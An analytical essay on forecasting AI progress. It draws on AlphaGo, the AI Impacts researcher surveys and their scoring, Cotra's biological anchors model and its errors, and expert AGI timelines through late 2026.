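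Brundage also asked how much of the jump came from better ideas rather than more hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. With a single GPU, a chip that runs neural networks quickly, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best older programs. Running the same algorithms on 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors, the largest version, raised its rating from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, or roughly from amateur to professional strength. A player with an 800-point lead wins about 99% of games.

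DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while at Facebook one or two people had built a Go program that climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in published results, but he could not tell whether it was still ahead after accounting for the extra hardware, data and staff.

If he is right, much of the pessimists' error was failing to foresee that a rich company would take up the problem. Forecasters could make the same mistake in any field that no rich company has entered yet. But this mistake is not evidence that progress is faster than expected in fields where companies already spend heavily.

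### Sudden jumps and slow climbs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a bolder lesson from AlphaGo Zero. He had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to improve gradually because skill in any field depends on much accumulated knowledge and on components that many firms build. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory had built it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no real threat to professionals to playing far better than them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI can gain ability very suddenly, even without improving its own design, and admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

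Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. Hardly anyone had invested in Go AI, either. Big jumps are easier in such a field because people haven't yet made the easy improvements. Companies now spend so much on general AI that fewer easy improvements should be left there.

Yudkowsky also argues, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, that people overestimate the gap in ability between an average person and Einstein, which is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took decades to reach the level of an average person might then pass Einstein almost at once.

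However, game programs have historically been slow to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two to cross the human range, according to Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). Progress in Go was also slower than AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol suggests. In 1997, 19 years before that win, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old after being given a head start of 11 stones.

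Grace's figures also help explain the sudden finish. She estimated that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles in power. At that rate, an 800-point gain takes 13 to 27 doublings, or decades of ordinary improvement in chips. DeepMind made a similar gain at Go by using hundreds of chips at once.

Slate Star Codex suggests that progress through the human range of performance can also be slow because a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Waymo's cars, for example, have quick reflexes and never get drunk, but they struggle with police traffic breaks.

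AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of grade-school word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In 2023, the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. By 2025, the leading models almost matched the world's best high-school competitors, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and in 2026 they solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

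In mathematics, AI took about five years to get from the level of a ten-year-old to beyond the best human problem solvers. That is slower than the overnight change Yudkowsky thought possible, but it is about an eighth of the time chess took. An estimate for mathematics based on the history of games would have been badly wrong.

### How the researcher surveys work

A few remarks about Go are too little evidence to judge how well experts forecast, but AI Impacts has collected a much larger record by asking researchers when they expect AI to reach various milestones. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They answered in May and June 2016, weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, so they could take it into account.

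Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe two repeats of the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2023 they paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views about the dangers of AI.

Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at StarCraft. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each person considers only a few tasks. About 250 people gave dates for each task in 2023, but some tasks had far fewer respondents in 2016, including StarCraft, which had 24.

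Half the respondents name the years by which a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats produce different answers, though they should be equivalent. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts, gives the example of writing a song good enough for the American top 40. Respondents asked for years typically gave this a 50% chance within ten years, while those asked for probabilities typically gave it 27.5%.

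To combine the answers, the team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every future year, and then averages the curves. If one respondent gives the StarCraft milestone a 90% chance within ten years and another gives it 20%, the average is 55%. The predicted date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

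These choices can move a date by many years. One task was for AI to beat the best Go players after playing no more practice games than those players had played. The combined forecast was 17.6 years, while the median answer among people who named years was 8.5. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

### Eight predictions and what happened

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024. Its respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table compares this and seven other predictions with the closest result so far. The 2016 dates count from the middle of that year.

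| Task | Survey | Predicted year | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2016 | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero practiced on 4.9 million games in 2017, while Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, given only a video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, but took data from the game instead of video |
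| Outscore professional testers at all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores at all 57 games in the usual set in 2020 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes' play | 2016 | 2028 | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels in 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems in 2025 |
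| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem without human help | 2024 | 2054 | An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | By April 2026, models could do tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | 2022 | The company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry in 2024, more slowly than a person |

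The game rows are hard to score. The leading laboratories largely turned from games to language models after 2019, so nobody may have seriously attempted StarCraft from video, and the task may have become feasible on time without anyone doing it. The Atari result is also open to dispute, since Levermore counted that task as unmet in 2023, perhaps because the usual set leaves out hundreds of Atari games. ARC-AGI-3 differs from the fourth task because its games are small and wait for the player to move, while a randomly chosen computer game might be a fast shooter.

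AI was ready for the Putnam about 25 years earlier than forecast, and for a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years earlier. The 2016 respondents were also wrong by decades about a harder task, routinely thinking up and proving theorems good enough for the top journals, which they expected AI to do in about 2060. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one model, which settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems by one ranking. People had supplied the problems, so this doesn't show that the model can choose good theorems to prove.

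The respondents were therefore wrong about the order as well as the dates. In 2016, they expected AI to fold laundry and play StarCraft first, and to solve Putnam problems 28 years later. That order roughly matches how hard the tasks are for people, since almost anyone can fold a shirt and very few can solve a Putnam problem, but folding a shirt proved harder for machines. By 2023, respondents expected AI to solve Putnam problems within ten years, but a Millennium Prize problem was one of only six tasks out of 39 that they thought would probably take longer.

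Mathematics may be an unusually bad case. Levermore checked all 32 of the 2016 tasks in February 2023, before the major advances in mathematics. He judged that AI had managed 10, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers' forecasts. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

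This score, which Levermore calls fairly good, is less impressive when compared with the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32). So the researchers judged the overall pace well but added little by predicting which tasks would come sooner. Levermore also found that they beat a random shuffle of their own forecasts, which scored 0.31, and his method of rounding their probabilities down may have made their score look worse than it should.

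In those years, AI managed a smaller share of the game tasks than of the others. Eight of the 32 tasks involved playing games or explaining moves in them, and AI had managed two of these, compared with eight of the other 24. Levermore's impression was that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing and coding, and slower at games and robotics.

### More recent forecasts

People who follow AI closely have recently been better at predicting AI's test scores. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

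| Test | End of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

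The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Todd found larger errors when he checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts from a panel he had joined. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, were the most pessimistic. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in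 yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure it would last, so he split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise in a straight line, whereas low scores tend to multiply. On this view, if a model's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% is more likely to reach 20% than 12%. Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, so he had some incentive to conclude that doubters underestimated progress. But he also names his one forecast that may prove too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

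Good forecasts of test scores have not settled how soon transformative AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree on where the scores are heading and still disagree by decades about transformative AI, because only one of them thinks the tests measure what matters.

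### How much the surprise at Go should have counted

Suppose that in 2016 someone thought it equally likely that experts generally underestimated the speed of AI progress, or that they overestimated it as often as they underestimated it. Suppose also that AI would master a game earlier than forecast 80% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much one surprise can change a belief. An early win at Go would raise the probability that experts generally underestimated progress from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

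The same person should also count the games that ran late. In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat the best players at *Angry Birds* by 2019, and Levermore judged that it still hadn't in 2023. By the same reasoning, one late game brings the 62% down to 39%. Few people outside the field heard about the missed *Angry Birds* forecast. Anyone who learns about AI from famous victories mostly sees the ones that came earlier than forecast, and will think experts are more pessimistic about AI progress than they are.

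The 2016 survey allows a more direct test. Levermore calculated how the researchers would have scored if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, as someone might have after the shock of Go. Their Brier score for the next six and a half years would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.29.

By 2026, such a speed-up would have looked wiser, since the mathematics forecasts were decades too late. But it would still have put the Putnam milestone in 2039, and the reasoning behind it would have been wrong, because the gains came mostly from language models, which are unlike AlphaGo. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as in AlphaProof, also contributed.

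AlphaGo did offer a useful clue about other fields in how it became strong. DeepMind's tests showed that the same neural networks got much better with more hardware, which Brundage took to be one of the main lessons. This led him to ask whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant with great skill in language, trained on its huge stores of data. He thought this was hard to answer, and warned that AlphaGo was a general method for building a narrow system. Still, his question pointed toward chatbots six years before ChatGPT.

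Forecasts that are too low on several unrelated tests are better evidence that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress than a miss on one game. Todd's record comes closer to this, since forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue all turned out too low within 18 months. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on total output or employment by now.

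## The reasoning that put transformative AI around 2050

Test scores alone don't show when transformative AI will arrive, so a date like 2050 needs a separate argument. The most influential one is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used brains and evolution, rather than the abilities of existing AI, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She then estimated when someone could afford that much.

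### How much computation?

Cotra wanted to estimate when there would be a single trained model whose many copies would be transformative. She defined transformative as making the economy grow about ten times faster, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. She focused on computation partly because it is easy to measure and partly because many successful AI methods had existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them work.

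For a neural network, her estimate of the arithmetic operations that training takes is

*operations = F × H × K × P^α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, and *P* is its number of weights. The model needs *K × P^α* training examples. In one of her own calculations, Cotra used 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for *α*, so a network with ten times as many weights needs about six times as many examples.

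*H* is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company.

Cotra's central figure for *F* was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain. A typical network that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. Cotra used a range of values for each quantity, and her median for horizons of this length was 3 × 10³⁴. Training AlphaStar, the largest run of 2019, took about 10²³ operations.

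She was most uncertain about the horizon. A customer service model could probably learn from examples a few minutes long or shorter. People can also reward a step now because they expect it to help later, as parents do with homework. Long decisions may also break down into short steps, which is how AlphaZero's network learned from its own search.

The case for long horizons is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by testing animals over whole lifetimes. Training might likewise require letting a model learn for months before measuring whether it had become a better learner.

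Cotra split the neural network estimate into three horizons and added three other comparisons, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized computation, with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
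| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that even the evolution estimate was too low.

The lifetime figure starts from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold because AI systems need far more practice than people. By her count, AlphaStar had 10,000 human lifetimes of practice. For evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10⁴ operations a second. She then multiplied by the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared.

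### From computation to a date

Three trends close the gap between the computation a transformative model needs and what someone can afford. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

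The calculation below follows the medium-horizon anchor. It starts in 2025 with Cotra's assumptions of a $1 billion budget and 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, and it halves the required computation every two and a half years. The spending cap is about $240 billion in 2025 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Operations needed | Largest budget | Operations it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10³³ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
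| 2035 | 4.7 × 10³² | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2044 | 3.9 × 10³¹ | $420 billion | 3.3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | $430 billion | 4.4 × 10³¹ |

The model becomes affordable in 2045. If the computation needed in 2020 was ten times greater, at 3 × 10³⁵ operations, the date moves only to 2049. After spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, cheaper chips and better algorithms still shrink the gap between needed and affordable computation by a factor of about 1.8 a year, so they make up a tenfold error in four years. Before then, while spending is also doubling, making up the same error takes less than three years.

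Cotra did this for every anchor and combined the results using her weights. She estimated a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. These dates mark when someone could afford the training, and building and deploying the model would take longer. But researchers might find a cheaper way than scaling up 2020 methods. In the post that released the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

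### What games contributed

Cotra used AlphaStar, the most expensive game-playing system of its day, to set a lower limit for her estimate. Its training cost around $1 million, and she reasoned that if so little computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ operations and gave less weight to values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, so AlphaStar counted as evidence that transformative AI was further away.

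Cotra also estimated how much computation it would take to train a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed an hour of play per example and a network of 3 billion weights, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Her formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. Under the genome anchor's assumptions, the training should have cost only a few million dollars. Her main evidence against that anchor was that nobody had succeeded despite various attempts.

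GPT-6 Astra's moves on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model can now do this, at least for small games. The result is just a loose check on Cotra's figure, because she had in mind a small model trained only to learn games.

In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. That is about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before 2012. AlphaGo Zero, at the top of the trend, was OpenAI's most visible example of spreading one training run over a great many chips.

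Such growth could not last. If training runs had grown tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero's roughly 10²³ operations in 2017, they would have reached 10³¹, Cotra's short-horizon median, in 2025. At her prices, a run of that size would have cost $25 trillion, most of a year's output of the American economy. Carey (2018) pointed this out in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of OpenAI's analysis. According to *On AI and Compute*, he also proposed a milestone much like Cotra's later lifetime anchor, the computation a human brain performs in 18 years.

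The trend OpenAI reported in training computation may already have ended when it published. By its count, training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as many, or 1.4 × 10²³. That is slightly more than Cotra's figure for AlphaStar two years later. Epoch AI also found signs that growth was slowing at the time. Self-play supplies as much practice as a laboratory can pay for, so it was easy to use a lot of computation on games. A trend that ended with AlphaGo Zero was therefore a poor guide to the rest of AI.

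Board games were a better guide to the effect of extra computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex can be played at any size, so Jones could make the problem harder in small steps, from a 3×3 board to 9×9.

Within the range where more training helped, ten times the computation added 500 Elo points. A player with twice the computation of its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so an 11×11 board should take about 49 times as much as a 9×9 board. Jones predicted the results on larger boards from curves fitted to smaller ones, and the predictions improved with every size he added.

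Jones found that performance improved smoothly, without the sudden jump he had thought possible. He also found that ten times more computation in training improved performance about as much as fifteen times more search during play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago.

These experiments support the idea behind Cotra's method, that small training runs can show what larger ones will achieve. But they came after her draft, and Jones only used Hex results to predict other Hex results. His curves cover five orders of magnitude of computation, whereas Cotra had to extrapolate from AlphaStar to a training run 5 to 18 orders of magnitude larger, and from playing StarCraft to transforming the economy. The Hex results don't show how much computation the step from StarCraft to the economy would take.

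### The input that was most wrong

In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that her dates have since moved even earlier, and examines why the original median now seems about twenty years too late.

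Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less foresaw the huge data centers of the 2020s. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's later data put the gain at about 200%, or threefold. Alexander writes that, with every input included, Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

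Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of how much computation it takes to train a network to match AlexNet. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at AlexNet's score but had no transformative system to aim at. Later research showed that measuring how efficiently networks match an old, easy standard underestimates progress on the hardest tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

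A change to this input alone moves the date in the medium-horizon example by twelve years:

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | First affordable year |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, about Cotra's assumption | 2045 |
| 1.7-fold, the rate in the AlexNet study | 2039 |
| 3-fold, Epoch AI's later figure | 2033 |

The date in the last row is somewhat too early by Cotra's own reasoning, because it requires algorithms to become more than a million times as efficient, beyond the cap she set on their improvement. The row still shows why a wrong growth rate distorts the forecast more than a wrong starting point, because a tenfold error in the anchor shifts the date by a fixed amount, about four years, while an error in the rate grows every year.

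In 2023, Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, and the median became 2030.

### Other objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level machines by about 2010 by comparing computers with the brain. According to *Bio Anchors*, a review of the dispute, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky put the right figure somewhere between the computation used by evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and that used in childhood, when an intelligent mind learns all it can from its experience. He thought new ideas would move AI from the first toward the second. Because no one could predict those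 ideas as a smooth gain in efficiency, he expected Cotra's method to give dates that were too late.

Karnofsky defended the model as a way to bound the date, and Epoch AI calls its estimate a "soft upper bound". Training one enormous network is a crude route to transformative AI, so if it becomes affordable by the 2050s, a cleverer route should arrive sooner. Read as an upper bound, Cotra's 2052 is compatible with Yudkowsky's earlier dates. Alexander concludes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late.

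The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, since on that assumption even rerunning evolution would eventually become affordable. Alexander replied that the date still depends on the other inputs. Nostalgebraist also warned briefly that the forecast for algorithms had little evidence behind it, and this turned out to be more important than the objection about chips.

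*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* criticizes Cotra for spending most of her time on the computation requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. The example above supports this criticism. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, added that the model was overconfident because it used single values for key trends when it should have used ranges.

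*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model, and that putting their estimates into the model implies about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. These answers are consistent only if the superforecasters rejected Cotra's estimate of the computation needed or the idea that enough computation would produce transformative AI, so their disagreement with her had little to do with the trends.

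### Dates from the record of research

In 2021, Davidson tried to estimate when AGI would arrive without relying on a theory of how to build it. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only that AI research began in 1956, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet produced AGI.

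The method extends a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1 in *N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is

*1 / (N + n)*

Each failure slightly lowers the estimated chance of success. Davidson chose *N* by looking at how often ambitious research fields had reached their central goals and at the rate of past transformative technologies. A value of 300 fits a field that is promising but very hard. With that value, and 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance of success was 1 in 364 for 2021 and about 4% by 2036.

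Counting each year as one attempt gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although AI research had far more people and computers in 2020. When Davidson counted research effort and computation instead, the chance roughly doubled. His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

These numbers are far below Cotra's because they don't take into account what AI systems can do. They are a useful starting point, but someone who began with Davidson's 8% in 2021 and then saw AI solve famous open problems in mathematics should have raised that estimate a lot.

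Karnofsky weighed these approaches together in 2021 in the *Most Important Century* series on his blog, Cold Takes. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He combined the methods by judgment, without a formula. His judgment was not fully independent of them, because he helped run Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Davidson did their work.

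### What researchers expected

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, most of whom had no such model, about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier in the year ChatGPT became famous.

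Another 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet this date is 69 years later than the one for tasks.

Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate may have made them more cautious.

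The survey's two question formats gave different dates here too. Respondents who were asked to name years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is therefore an average of roughly 2040 and 2057. When respondents instead estimated how far their own field had come toward human level during their careers, a simple projection from the median answer reached human level in 19 years.

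Yudkowsky had teased Cotra with "Platt's law", an old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Her median date was 32 years away when she published it. The surveys don't fit this pattern, because their forecast date was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey used a strict definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100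 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050.

The panel's median date of 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The panel's other dates, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become 20% and 60%, and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, but their median date was 2047, so their overall chance reaches 50% slightly earlier.

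The panel answered before that autumn's mathematical proofs and near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores. Even during the survey, AI was close to reaching the level in one of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On May 8, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do this for tasks that take 3 hours and 6 minutes.

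### The much earlier dates of late 2026

In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%. Both men work for a company that sells AI, but forecasters outside the laboratories also give early dates. In the 2025 survey, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, and AI Futures Project notes that naively extrapolating from the survey's accuracy on test scores would put such AI on schedule.

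Crox's recalculation shows that the faster growth of effective computation explains part of the difference from Cotra's 2052. Forecasters have also changed how they estimate the computation needed. Cotra had to guess it from brains and worms because no AI of 2020 could do long tasks. The AI Futures Project instead extends the trend in METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can finish. It extends the trend to an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This method bases the forecast on observed work, but it assumes that AI able to finish long enough coding tasks could replace engineers.

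A 2026 update moved the project's dates slightly earlier, but they have shifted in both directions. One forecaster who worked on the model gave a median for AGI of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025, the last change after corrections to the model. Because a forecast a few years out can shift by a year or two with every correction, the difference between 2028 and 2031 is much less informative than the difference between 2030 and 2052.

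The dates also refer to different events. Legg's Minimal AGI can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can, which falls well short of beating a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation. An Automated Coder only has to write software. Cotra's date was for a model able to push economic growth to about 30% a year. Legg could be right about 2028 and the LEAP panel about 2050, and 30% growth could still come later than both.

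## What it would take for capable AI to transform the world

AI can have an ability for years before that ability changes how people live. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. But engineers had designed aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations for decades without the proof, and the proof doesn't make their calculations faster. Yao's question of why wins at chess and Go had barely changed the economy therefore applies to mathematics too.

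### Ways to measure a transformation

Karnofsky's standard, a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, is hard to apply while the change is under way. Britain had no growth statistics in 1790, and people there could reasonably have disagreed about how much steam engines mattered.

*Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists several other definitions that are easier to check. Under one, AI is transformative if it does most of the world's full-time jobs or earns more than half of the world's wages. Another requires AI to make major discoveries on its own, and a third requires irreversible changes in power, for example through constant surveillance.

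These tests can conflict. If AI did half of the world's work at a hundredth of what people charge, it would come close to passing the test based on jobs but would earn only about 1% of all wages.

Growth in output is the most common measure of transformation, partly because governments already publish it, but it leaves out a lot. Output statistics count what people pay for chatbots, and many users pay nothing. In a mid-2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought the average American user would want about $450 to give up chatbots for a month. The same experts expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Ten more years of life would matter greatly even if growth hardly changed.

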